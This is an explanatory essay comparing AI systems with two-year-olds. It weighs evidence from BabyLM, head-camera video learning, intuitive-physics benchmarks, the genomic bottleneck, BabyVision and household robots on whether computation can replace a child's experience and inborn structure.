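Yudkowsky had expected a paradigm change that no smooth trend could capture. Alexander thinks none had come by early 2026. The nearest candidate is the practice, common since 2024, of letting models do much more computation while answering, but he considers it too small a change to qualify. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disagrees, arguing that this practice explains much of the recent acceleration and changed the relationship between computation and ability that Cotra relied on.

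The same post makes the more general point that if an estimate multiplies five quantities and each is wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically off by less than a factor of five. This fails if one of the quantities could be wrong without limit. In the toddler argument, people can put bounds on the errors in the brain's rate and the size of training runs, but not on the error in the multiple in step 4. If known methods can't learn some of a two-year-old's abilities from the experience that developers can give them, no amount of extra computation will be enough.

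## Whether computation can make up for a child's experience and inborn structure

Premise B3 of the brute-force argument assumes that extra computation can make up for a machine's lack of a child's experience and inborn structure.

Developers can try to make up for a child's experience and inborn structure with computation in two ways. They can use the same data but train a bigger network or go over the data more times. Or they can train on far more data than a child ever receives, which also takes more computation and helps only if the data contains the necessary information. Researchers have tried both, in some cases with video from cameras that small children wore on their heads.

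### What a two-year-old has seen and heard

A child who is awake for eleven hours a day has been awake for about 8,000 hours, or 2.9 × 10⁷ seconds, by their second birthday. Young babies are awake for less time each day, so the true figure is probably a little lower.

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 4 to 14 million by age two. An online essay, *AI Learning Efficiency*, gives a deliberately exaggerated upper limit of about 105 million words by age four, assuming a child hears 100 words a minute for twelve hours every day. At that rate, the child would hear about half as many by age two.

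GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 225 billion words, which is 16,000 to 56,000 times as many as a two-year-old has heard. For a model trained on 10¹³ tokens, the ratio is between half a million and two million. According to a 2025 article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the developmental psychologist Laura Schulz compared GPT-4's training data to the population of Tokyo and a child's to the people in her lecture room.

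Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks that counting words misses most of what children learn from. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) gives his estimate. By age four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye has about a million optic nerve fibres, and LeCun assumes that each fibre carries ten bytes per second, so the two eyes take in a total of about 10¹⁵ bytes over that time. A model trained on 10¹³ tokens has processed between 10¹³ and 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, and LeCun estimates that the child has received about 50 times as much data. His more recent estimate, reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, is 10¹⁴ bytes for the child, about the same as all the text on the internet. Assuming one byte per second for each fibre instead of ten would explain the lower figure. A two-year-old has been awake for about half as long, so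 the same calculations give 6 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

Critics object that most of these bytes are redundant. A living room looks almost the same from one second to the next, and both eyes see nearly the same scene. Streaming services strip out this kind of repetition, and an hour of their video takes about a gigabyte. At that rate, 8,000 hours of a toddler's view would take 8 × 10¹² bytes, less than the text used to train a large language model. Text also compresses, but much less than raw video.

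LeCun replies that redundancy makes the data useful. In self-supervised learning, a network learns by predicting a hidden part of its data from the rest, and it could learn nothing if the two parts were unrelated. That is true, but a child still learns less from the thousandth hour in the same kitchen than from the first, even if both hours contain the same number of bytes. Children born blind receive none of this data and still learn to talk and reason. The number of bytes is therefore not a reliable measure of how much a child has had to learn from, and training networks on a child's data is a better test.

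### Language models trained on a child's share of words

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train the best language model on a limited number of words. Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023), in *Call for Papers*, set limits of 10 million words for one track and 100 million for another, and based the training text on what children hear. The smaller limit is about the number of words a two-year-old has heard. Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, so a child would need 14 to 50 years to hear 100 million.

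*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that the organisers want cheaper ways to train models, and models enough like children that experiments on them could teach us something about people. Many of the tests use pairs of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the 2026 tests, which also cover general knowledge, keeping track of things as a story moves them, and whether a model learns words in roughly the order children do.

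Models can learn a good deal of grammar from this much text. The winning entries in the first round outscored some models trained on trillions of words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). Their advantage came from a better design. Many other teams presented easy material first, as parents often do, and mostly gained little.

*BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) records that the 2024 challenge had 32 entries in the 10-million-word track and 18 in the 100-million-word track, and that a system called GPT-BERT won both. Its developers trained one network both to predict the next word and to fill in words missing from the middle of a sentence. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that entries trained with more computation tended to score higher. Since the word limit stayed the same, this is direct evidence that computation can partly make up for a shortage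 of data.

The organisers have also tried to give models more of what a child has. One track added images to the text, and another let a small model learn by interacting with a larger one. For 2026 they merged both into the main tracks. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) gives the reasons: few teams had entered, no entry trained with images had beaten the organisers' baseline models, and no interactive entry had beaten the baselines in the 100-million-word text track. Perhaps tests of this kind don't require pictures or conversation, or perhaps nobody yet knows how to make a model learn from them as a child does.

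The 2026 round added a multilingual track in English, Dutch and Chinese, and a separate Chinese competition attracted 18 teams. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that adapting training to the Chinese writing system was one of the leading approaches in that competition. This gain again came from design, so the BabyLM results only partly support brute force.

They also provide little direct evidence about two-year-olds, who would fail most of the tests, which cover adult grammar and written questions. However, the models read text with the words already separated, while children have to pick words out of continuous speech.

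### Learning words from one child's video

Vong and colleagues came closer to a toddler's situation by using recordings from a single child, who wore a head camera for a few hours a week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They took 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, containing about 225,000 words, from 61 hours of video.

The system has two connected networks. One turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for an utterance. Training adjusts both so that a frame and the words spoken at that moment get similar lists, while frames and words from different moments get dissimilar ones. The system can learn to connect the word "ball" with balls, without anyone labeling them, because people tend to say the word when a ball is in view.

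The researchers tested the system by giving it a word and four frames and counting how often it chose the right frame. It scored 61.6% across 22 words, compared with 25% for guessing. When they shuffled the training data so that utterances no longer matched frames, the score fell to 26.7%, which shows that the system had learned from the pairing.

They compared this with CLIP, a similar system that OpenAI trained on 400 million images with captions from the web. CLIP scored 66.7%, only five percentage points higher, despite training on more than ten thousand times as many pairs. But in another test, with 64 kinds of object photographed on a white background, the child-trained system scored 34.7% and CLIP 99.4%. The child's recordings were nearly enough to recognise things in that child's own surroundings, but recognising the same kinds of thing when they looked different took far more data,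 or at least far more varied data.

By 18 to 24 months, toddlers understand about 300 words on average, and they recognise familiar kinds of object in unfamiliar pictures. But they have also had much more experience than the system. The 61 hours cover about 1% of S's waking time over those months, and the transcripts contain perhaps 1 or 2% of the words S heard. A network trained on everything S saw and heard might generalise much better, but nobody has such a recording.

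Some of the system's mistakes come from its narrow data. For example, adults mostly said "hand" while S was playing with sand, so the system associated the word with sand. The system also learned from still frames, which probably makes verbs hard to learn, and it went over the same recordings many times. But it had no built-in rules about what words can mean, which children need according to some theories. Vong and colleagues conclude that such rules aren't essential for a real start on word learning, though they don't claim that children lack them.

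### Scaling up a child's view

In 2021 Emin Orhan, one of Vong's co-authors, trained networks on increasing amounts of this kind of video and extended the trend in their performance. He estimated that they would need between a million and a billion years of video to match people on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted by what they show.

In 2023 he repeated the exercise, but increased the size of the networks and the sharpness of the images along with the amount of video. His largest network had 633 million parameters, and he used up to 5,000 hours of video. He estimated that a network of 2.5 billion parameters could roughly match people after 20,000 hours, which is 2.3 years of continuous video, or about five years of a child's waking life.

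The second estimate is probably the best evidence for B3 in perception. Orhan calculated that with big enough networks and sharp enough images, both of which require more computation, an ordinary learning method could make do with a child's amount of experience. But he extrapolated to a network four times as big as any he had trained, with four times as much video. His two estimates also differ by a factor of at least several hundred thousand, so such conclusions depend heavily on what the researcher holds fixed.

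### Intuitive physics from video

A toddler also knows that a toy still exists when it rolls behind the sofa. Psychologists study such knowledge in babies who can't yet talk by showing them two similar events, one of which is physically impossible. Babies tend to look longer at the impossible event, which suggests that they expected something else. This is called the violation-of-expectation method.

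*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to V-JEPA, a video model developed at Meta. During training, V-JEPA is given videos with parts missing and predicts a summary of each missing part. The summary is a list of numbers that the network learns to compute, so it can leave out unpredictable details such as the exact movement of leaves. The researchers showed the trained model pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and measured how far its predictions were from what came next. They counted a pair as correct if the error was larger for the impossible video.

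V-JEPA got 98% of pairs right on one benchmark, IntPhys, where guessing would score 50%. On two others it scored 66% and 62%. A model that predicted pixels and two general-purpose models that could answer questions about video did little better than untrained networks. V-JEPA was good at detecting that an object had vanished or changed shape, but it was close to chance when objects collided or passed through one another.

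The researchers also varied the amount of data, cutting a collection of instructional videos that would take 15 years to watch down to as little as 128 hours, or about 0.1% of the original. In every case they trained the model on the equivalent of 30 years of viewing, so it went over the 128 hours about 2,000 times. Accuracy barely changed, and even the smallest collection gave more than 70% on each property they considered. The content of the videos mattered more. When the collection showed only simple motions, such as throwing, the model scored almost at chance.

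Results were very different on a harder benchmark, IntPhys 2. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on all 472 hours of SAYCam, the collection of head-camera recordings from S and two other children. It scored 50%, which is chance. The 128-hour model from Garrido and colleagues scored 54%, and people scored 96%. A later and larger V-JEPA model scored 52%, no better than the 128-hour model, although it was trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, over 200 times as many hours as a two-year-old has been awake.

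This doesn't rule out learning physics from video. SAYCam contains much less than a child sees, the models all came from two related families, and another method might learn more from the same recordings. But Su and colleagues suspect that something other than quantity is missing. A child moves, reaches and drops things, and sees the results. The recordings show those results but not what the child was trying to do.

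A 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein makes this suspicion more plausible. They put pairs of kittens in a carousel, where one kitten walked while the other rode in a basket and saw much the same things. The walking kittens developed normal visual control of their movements. The riding kittens didn't put out their paws when lowered towards a surface, although they recovered within days once they could move about freely. Even a brain with all its inborn structure seems to need experience of its own actions for some kinds of learning, and more video wouldn't provide that experience.

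### Core knowledge

Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist, attributes babies' early competence to *core knowledge*, a small set of inborn systems for representing things such as objects, number, space and other agents. The object system leads babies to expect that objects move along continuous paths and don't pass through each other. Experience adds to these systems, so a baby doesn't have to work out from scratch that the world contains objects.

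Much of the evidence is how early the expectations appear. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman placed a box behind a flat screen and let five-month-olds watch the screen swing backwards. The babies looked longer when the screen seemed to swing through the box than when the box stopped it. They could hardly have learned this by handling boxes, because babies that age barely do.

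Garrido and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the idea that core knowledge has to be built in. Their network started with no concept of an object and learned that objects persist. A five-month-old has been awake for over a thousand hours, several times as long as their smallest video collection, so the fact that an expectation appears early doesn't alone prove that it is inborn.

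However, the network needed the equivalent of 30 years of viewing to learn from those 128 hours. That amounts to seeing the footage about two thousand times, and a baby can't repeat its first weeks that way. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a machine with enough computation can do without some inborn structure, but it is much weaker evidence about how babies learn. The network also failed on solidity, one of the expectations that core knowledge is supposed to supply.

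Controlled rearing would settle more, but researchers can only do it with animals. In 2013 Justin Wood raised newly hatched chicks in chambers where the only object they saw was a virtual one, shown on a screen from a narrow range of angles. Most could still recognise it from new angles. A chick's brain evidently starts with either much of what it needs to recognise objects or a way to learn it from very little experience.

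### The genomic bottleneck

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador makes a more general case for inborn structure, arguing that most animal behaviour doesn't come from clever learning. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a spider hatches ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig as their biological parents do.

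Zador describes two nested processes. In the outer one, evolution extracts regularities from the lives of enormous numbers of animals and stores them in the genome. In the inner one, each animal learns during its lifetime, starting from what the genome supplies. Rats, for example, are born with a tendency to form maps of places, but each rat has to learn the layout of its own surroundings. Artificial networks usually start from random values, so training has to supply both what evolution gives an animal and what the animal learns.

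This inheritance has to fit into a small space. Like Moravec, Zador points out that the genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain. To name one of the brain's 10¹¹ or so neurons takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is roughly 10¹¹. With 10¹⁴ connections, a complete wiring list would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has 3 × 10⁹ letters at two bits each, or about 6 × 10⁹ bits, which is less than a gigabyte. The list is some 600,000 times too long. (The worm *C. elegans* has no such problem, since its genome could hold the wiring of its 302 neurons many times over.)

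Zador concludes that the genome must contain compact rules for wiring a brain. He calls this need for compactness the *genomic bottleneck* and suspects it is an advantage, because a short set of rules has to capture what is generally useful and leave out accidental detail.

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with two artificial networks. The larger one performs a task. The smaller one acts as its genome. It takes the labels of any two neurons in the larger network and computes how strongly to connect them. The researchers trained the larger network for a while, trained the smaller one to reproduce its connections, rebuilt the larger one from the connections the smaller one computed, and repeated the cycle.

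For recognising handwritten digits, the larger network had about 600,000 parameters and the smaller one about 2,000. Before further training, the rebuilt network recognised 94% of digits, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for a random one. With more than thousandfold compression, it still recognised 79%. On colour photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as cats and aeroplanes, a network rebuilt after 92-fold compression recognised 76% before further training, compared with 89% after full training. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) describes similar compression without loss of performance in networks with internal feedback.

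So a small "genome" can hold a surprising amount of competence, and developers can find one with ordinary training. But the rebuilt networks in the photograph task learned no faster than random ones. They only started further along the same learning curve. When Shuvaev and colleagues took a network bred for digits and trained it on pictures of clothing, it learned slightly more slowly than a network with no inheritance. They had more success when they carried early visual layers over from the photographs to house numbers. In these experiments, networks inherited skills much more easily than the ability to learn new ones.

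Zador's best examples are also of animals that learn very little. He acknowledges that people spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal, so inborn skills probably explain less of a two-year-old's abilities than of a spider's. A better way of learning could still be inborn, and may matter more to a child than inborn skills.

### Whether developers can buy what evolution supplied

A defender of brute force can accept all of this and reply that machines can acquire the same structure from more data. In computer vision, for example, designers build convolutional networks so that a pattern learned in one part of an image is recognized everywhere else in it. Transformers have to learn to do this from data. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google found that transformers did slightly worse than convolutional networks when trained on about 1.3 million images, and slightly better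 when trained on 300 million. More data made up for the missing structure, and this took at most about 230 times as many images.

Zador's two processes also suggest that comparing a language model's training data with a child's is unfair. If training does evolution's work as well as the child's, only part of those 10¹³ tokens corresponds to childhood. It would be fairer to count the examples a trained model needs for something new. GPT-3 could use an invented word in a sentence after reading one definition of it, which is at least as quick as a toddler. (It kept nothing once the conversation was over.)

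This reply is fairly strong for language and object recognition, where developers have vast amounts of relevant data and the experiments show that size, repetition and variety can make up for a lot. It is weaker where the data lacks the relevant information. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, points out in the MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences article that whatever evolution gave infants has very little to do with language. People with that inheritance wrote all the text, so a model can pick up some of it second-hand, such as the fact that cups fall when pushed off tables. It is uncertain how much of a toddler's skill with actual cups a model can acquire this way, and the scores on IntPhys 2 give no reason to expect that more video would provide the rest.

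Developers can also build the structure in. An MIT group did this for a competition, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, to give machines an infant's common sense. Its program combined a neural network with an explicit model of how agents choose actions to reach their goals, and it succeeded on 98% of a series of tasks based on infant development. But the researchers had to know what structure to build, and brute force is supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

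A child's inborn drive to seek out things worth learning is especially easy to overlook in these experiments. In a study described in the same article, 144 babies looked longer at animated animals they hadn't seen before than at familiar ones, in a pattern that matched a mathematical model of efficient exploration. A head camera records the results of such choices. S turned towards whatever was interesting, picked things up and brought them close, and adults talked about what S was doing. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that their system benefited from this. A curious child had already selected the experience it learned from, and a machine that had to gather its own would need some way of deciding where to look.

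## How current AI systems compare with two-year-olds

Comparing a machine with a two-year-old requires a list of what two-year-olds do. Doctors use short checklists. The one from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention lists things that at least three-quarters of children do by a given age, such as saying two words together and eating with a spoon by their second birthday. Psychologists' experiments reveal other abilities that parents might not notice. The table draws on both the checklists and the experiments.

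| Area | What most two-year-olds do | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and physical events | Search for a toy after it moves out of sight; expect solid things to block each other | Hiding games; how long children look at possible and impossible events |
| Seeing and space | Recognise familiar things in pictures and from new angles; know when an adult can't see something | Pointing at pictures; games of finding and fetching |
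| Language | Say about 300 words, join two or more together, follow simple instructions | Checklists for parents; which of two films a child watches on hearing a sentence |
| Other people | Work out what someone is trying to do, and often help | Staged mishaps; animations of simple characters |
| Movement and handling | Run, kick a ball, walk up a few stairs, stack blocks, use a spoon | Scored play sessions with a trained examiner |

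Two-year-olds vary a lot. At 24 months, the tenth with the smallest vocabularies say fewer than about 60 different words, and the tenth with the largest say more than 500. A machine's abilities could therefore fall anywhere in a wide range and still be at a two-year-old's level.

A child's abilities also tend to develop together, which is why a short test can be used to estimate a child's overall development. Machines don't share this pattern, as Stellan Ohlsson and colleagues showed in 2015. They gave the verbal part of a standard IQ test for young children to ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts supplied largely by volunteers. ConceptNet scored about as well as an average four-year-old. It did well on vocabulary and word similarities, but badly on questions that need common sense, such as why people shake hands. When the clues described a big yellowish-brown cat that lives in Africa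 and has a mane if it is male, its top answers were "dog" and "farm".

Ohlsson and colleagues warned against concluding from ConceptNet's score that it had a four-year-old's verbal abilities. A four-year-old with that score can also hold a conversation, follow a story and argue with a parent. ConceptNet could do none of these things, and the test result did not show this.

### Objects and physical events

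Suppose an adult hides a toy in one hand, puts the hand under a cloth, leaves the toy there, and then shows the child the empty hand. Most two-year-olds look under the cloth. They have kept track of an object they didn't see move.

Researchers usually test machines on this kind of knowledge with video. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,416 realistic clips of about ten seconds each, made with a video-game engine. It covers four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and don't pass through each other. The V-JEPA models trained on head-camera footage and other video did badly on this benchmark.

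Each scene comes as a set of four clips. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. In two of the clips, the ball moves as it should, changing direction when it hits a brick and rolling straight on when there is none. The other two swap the outcomes, so the ball passes through the brick or swerves when there is no brick. Each movement is possible in one clip and impossible in another, so a model can't succeed by learning which movements look odd. In every scene, something blocks the view for a while or the camera turns away, so the viewer has to remember what was there.

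Adults judged 96% of the clips correctly, and guessing would give 50%. The best model, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best general-purpose model, scored 55.6% overall and 64% on the easiest scenes. The models' scores are on the high side because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run.

They did not test any two-year-olds, who might not do well either. In 2000, Neil Berthier and colleagues rolled a ball down a ramp behind a screen with four doors. A wall across the ramp stopped the ball, and the top of the wall stuck out above the screen, so anyone who understood that the wall was solid could tell which door the ball was behind. Two-year-olds chose more or less at random, and only the three-year-olds did reliably better than chance. Yet babies a few months old look longer when a ball seems to have passed through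 a wall.

A child can have an expectation about solid objects and fail to use it when deciding where to search. If asked whether each IntPhys 2 clip was realistic, many two-year-olds would probably score near 50% as well. The models of mid-2025 were far below adults in complicated scenes. A fairer comparison with small children would use simple scenes and measure surprise. Tested that way, V-JEPA does much better, scoring 98% on the original IntPhys. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had to answer in words, scored only 56% on those simple scenes.

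### Seeing and spatial reasoning

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 picture questions that require very little language to solve. The 22 types include following one line through a tangle, finding the drawing that differs from the rest, matching an object to its shadow, and counting the blocks in a pile where some are hidden. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. In January 2026, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 14.2%.

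The researchers also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children from one school population, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds.

Despite the name, no babies or two-year-olds took part. The question types came from developmental tests and textbooks for children under 12, and some, such as working out which cube a flat pattern folds into, are far too hard for a toddler. On this small sample, one model already scored higher than three-year-olds.

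Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they turn pictures into something like a verbal description and lose the exact shapes. In one question, lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. People follow the lines with their eyes, but Gemini's written reasoning described each route in words ("curves down", "goes up to green"), switched to the wrong line at a crossing and so swapped two of the bins.

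Scores rose very quickly after that. Kimi, the AI brand of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, published a comparison in July 2026 in which Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5% on BabyVision, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9% and Moonshot's own Kimi K3 85.7%. That is close to the adult average. However, these models could write and run Python programs while they worked, for example to enlarge part of a picture. The January models had no such help, so the two sets of scores don't show how much came from better models and how much from the tool. (Several of BabyVision's authors work at Moonshot, though its model came third in that comparison.)

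*ResVision* (2026) helps explain what had been going wrong. It describes a different way to resize pictures and to inspect details without losing the surrounding context. Averaged over four models, this method raised scores much more on some kinds of question than on others.

| Type of question | Picture given directly | With *ResVision*'s method |
|---|---|---|
| Telling fine details apart | 42% | 78% |
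| Recognising patterns | 64% | 90% |
| Spatial perception | 40% | 68% |
| Following lines and paths | 40% | 51% |

Poor image input probably caused much of what looked like a missing ability in January. A person would also struggle to find the odd one out in a blurred photocopy. Image quality explains less of the models' trouble with following lines, where scores improved least. In that task, the models may lack something toddlers have, but it's hard to be sure while scores are rising this fast.

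### Whether larger models do better on basic abilities

If brute force works, larger models should do better at simple tasks as well as difficult ones. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 230 models that accept pictures as well as text, released up to early 2025. Its 1,503 questions cover twelve abilities, ordered roughly by the age at which the psychologist Jean Piaget thought children acquire them, from early ones such as object permanence to late ones such as understanding machinery.

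People averaged 87%, and the best model, OpenAI's o1, averaged 75%. GPT-4o scored slightly above people on using tools (97%) and understanding intentions (85%). But it scored only 53% on object permanence, where people scored 88%, and 43% on seeing things from another person's position, where people scored 92%.

For each ability, the researchers then fitted a line relating the models' scores to their number of parameters. On seven of the nine more basic abilities, larger models gained significantly less than they did on the advanced ones. On perspective-taking, larger models did worse. Chen and colleagues found that, within one family of models, going from 4 billion parameters to 235 billion raised the BabyVision score only from 14.6% to 22.2%, and the 8-billion model did slightly worse than the 4-billion one.

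This is the most direct evidence against B3 for toddler-type abilities, and it counts against the simplest version of brute force, in which developers just make the same model bigger. But developers can also use more computation by letting a model work longer on each question. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing models trained to reason step by step with their ordinary counterparts, and found no significant difference on ten of the twelve abilities. More recent evidence fits less well with that result. By July 2026, several models that reason at length were scoring above 80% on BabyVision, though with Python.

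The split between basic and advanced abilities also varied between models. QVQ-72B-Preview, an open reasoning model, had almost the opposite profile to GPT-4o, with 83% on perspective-taking and 31% on intentions. Since a 72-billion-parameter model could do that well on perspective-taking, other models' low scores don't show that the ability is out of reach for this kind of system. Li and colleagues also found that models scored more than six percentage points higher when the prompt briefly described the concept being tested, so the models apparently had some relevant knowledge that they weren't using.

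Two-year-olds would also find the perspective-taking questions hard. They understand that an adult behind a barrier can't see a toy that they can see themselves, but not yet that the same object *looks different* from the other side. Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, say children develop this second ability at 36 months at the earliest, and report that GPT-4o fails at it.

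### Words and sentences

Two-year-olds understand more grammar than they use in their own short sentences. In 1990 Letitia Naigles showed children of about 25 months a film in which a duck pushed a rabbit into a squat while both waved their arms. Some children heard "the duck is gorping the bunny" and others heard "the duck and the bunny are gorping". Naigles then showed the two actions on separate screens. Children who had heard the first sentence tended to watch the pushing, and the others tended to watch the waving. They had never heard the verb before, so they had used the structure of the sentence to guess what it meant.

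Language models do this easily in writing. Current models also hold long conversations, translate and summarise books, and answer more than 90% of the graduate-level science questions in one test on Kimi's list. A good model would score near the maximum on any vocabulary or grammar test that a two-year-old could take, if it received the questions in a form it could process.

It would be odd, though, to say such a model has passed through a two-year-old's level of language. Most of what toddlers say and hear is about the things around them. To obey "get your other shoe", a child has to pick the words out of continuous speech, see one shoe, remember or guess where the other is, walk there and bring it back. A chatbot understands the sentence at least as well as the child and can explain why "other" implies two shoes, but getting the shoe depends on abilities from every other row of the table.

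### Reading goals and helping

Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello carried out the best-known experiments on toddlers' helpfulness in 2006, with 24 children aged 18 months. An adult got into difficulty in ten ways. In one, he accidentally dropped a clothes peg while hanging up washing and couldn't reach it. In another, he walked into the closed doors of a cabinet with his hands full of magazines. He didn't ask for help, and he gave no reward or thanks. He looked only at the object for the first ten seconds, then at the child as well, and after twenty seconds he mentioned the problem aloud.

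Each task had a control version with nearly the same movements but no problem to solve. For example, the adult threw the peg down on purpose, or bumped into the cabinet while trying to put the magazines on top of it. In six of the ten tasks, children helped significantly more often when the adult needed it than in the control, so they weren't just interested in the objects. Of the 24 children, 22 helped at least once, usually within the first ten seconds, before the adult had looked at them.

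To help an adult, a child has to understand what the adult wants, think of a way to provide it, be physically able to do it, and want to help. Tests for machines mostly cover the first of these requirements.

One of them, the *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021), builds on experiments with infants such as one from 1995 by György Gergely and colleagues. Twelve-month-olds watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a larger one. When the barrier was gone, they looked longer if the circle still jumped than if it went straight there, as though they expected it to take the sensible route. The benchmark uses similar animations. According to *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022), each item shows a character's behaviour in eight trials and then a ninth that may or may not fit. The five sets of tasks test whether a model expects characters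 to

- move efficiently towards their goals,
- keep wanting the same object, even if it moves,
- have different preferences from one another,
- go for a goal they can reach when another is blocked, and
- take a necessary step first, such as removing a barrier.

In 2023, Gala Stojnić and colleagues tested 11-month-olds and several neural networks on the benchmark. The babies expected characters to pursue objects, not places, and to take efficient routes. The networks did not reproduce these expectations. The program in the 2022 paper reproduced them with nearly perfect accuracy on most of the tasks. But its designers had built in the assumption that characters have goals and choose actions to reach them, so, like the MIT program for DARPA's competition, it is little evidence for brute force.

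General-purpose models have since become good at answering questions about intentions, judging by GPT-4o's 85%. A current model would very likely suggest opening the door if it were shown a photograph of a man with an armful of magazines in front of a closed cabinet. But someone has to show it the photograph and ask, whereas the 18-month-olds noticed the problem on their own while they had other things to do. An engineer could connect a model to a camera and tell it to look out for people who need help, but the hard part might then be stopping it from helping when nobody wanted it to. Warneken and Tomasello's control tasks, run with a robot in place of the child and no instruction beforehand, would be a good test of that.

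### Walking, grasping and handling new objects

Most children can run by age two, after a great deal of practice at walking. Karen Adolph and colleagues recorded children between 12 and 19 months old at play in 2012 and found that they took about 2,400 steps and fell 17 times an hour.

Robots have largely caught up with two-year-olds at walking, mostly through brute-force computation. Developers have thousands of simulated copies of a robot practise at once, falling repeatedly as they learn, and then load the resulting network into a real machine. In April 2025 a humanoid robot called Tiangong Ultra finished a half-marathon in Beijing in 2 hours and 40 minutes. It needed several battery changes, and most of the 21 robots that started didn't finish, but no two-year-old could run 21 kilometres. The race did not test walking across a floor covered in toys, which toddlers practise often.

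Hand skills are harder for robots to learn. A robot can learn to pick up a wet sponge in simulation only if the simulation models the sponge accurately, and contact between soft or slippery things is difficult to simulate. So developers mostly train these skills on recordings of people operating robots by remote control, which are slow and expensive to collect.

In 2025, the American company Physical Intelligence reported some of the best results for robots in unfamiliar homes. It trained a model called π0.5 on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile two-armed robots in roughly 100 homes and similar places, together with data from other robots and from the web. The researchers then put a robot in three homes that were not in the training data and told it to do jobs such as putting dishes in the sink or clothes in a laundry basket. It could keep working on a messy room for ten minutes or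 more. Performance in new homes rose with the number of training homes until it was close to that of a model trained in the test home itself. This is good evidence that variety in the data can produce skills that carry over to new places. But the robot had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly while putting things away.

In November 2025 the company reported that a later model, which also learned from its own attempts and from people's corrections, had folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. A two-year-old couldn't fold even one shirt properly, but can pick up nearly anything of the right size at the first attempt, even if it wriggles, and can find out what an unknown object does by shaking, twisting and dropping it.

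Other results from that year were less encouraging. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams trained simulated robots on 50 long household tasks, and the winners earned 26% of the available credit. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried NEO, a humanoid sold for use in the home, a person controlled it remotely for every task she saw. A video of a household robot is hard to judge without knowing whether someone was operating it, whether it had practised in that room, and how many attempts the developers left out.

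### Moravec's paradox

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. That same year, the best household robots struggled with drawer handles. Moravec described this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He thought it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement.

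Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at it, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. People find mathematics hard because their brains aren't well adapted to it. Walking across a room seems easy to them because they don't notice how much work their brains are doing. On this account, the apparent paradox comes from a mistake about which tasks are difficult.

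Luo and colleagues have another explanation. Children learn simple things first and build on them, so an adult who can reason about physics already knew as a baby that objects persist. Language models learn complicated abilities directly from text, without the simple ones those abilities rest on in people. That would explain why they fail at things toddlers can do, and why a small change in the wording of a difficult problem can lead them to a wrong answer. The researchers don't think this limit is permanent, and propose generating large amounts of training data designed to teach the basic concepts.

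Li and colleagues, who include all three writers of the Luo paper, found mixed evidence for this. Across their models, scores on basic abilities such as object permanence were only weakly related to scores on advanced ones, as one would expect if the models hadn't built the advanced abilities on the basic ones. But scores on most of the basic abilities predicted how well a model performed on other researchers' tests. This may be because the basic abilities matter, or just because better models are better at most things.

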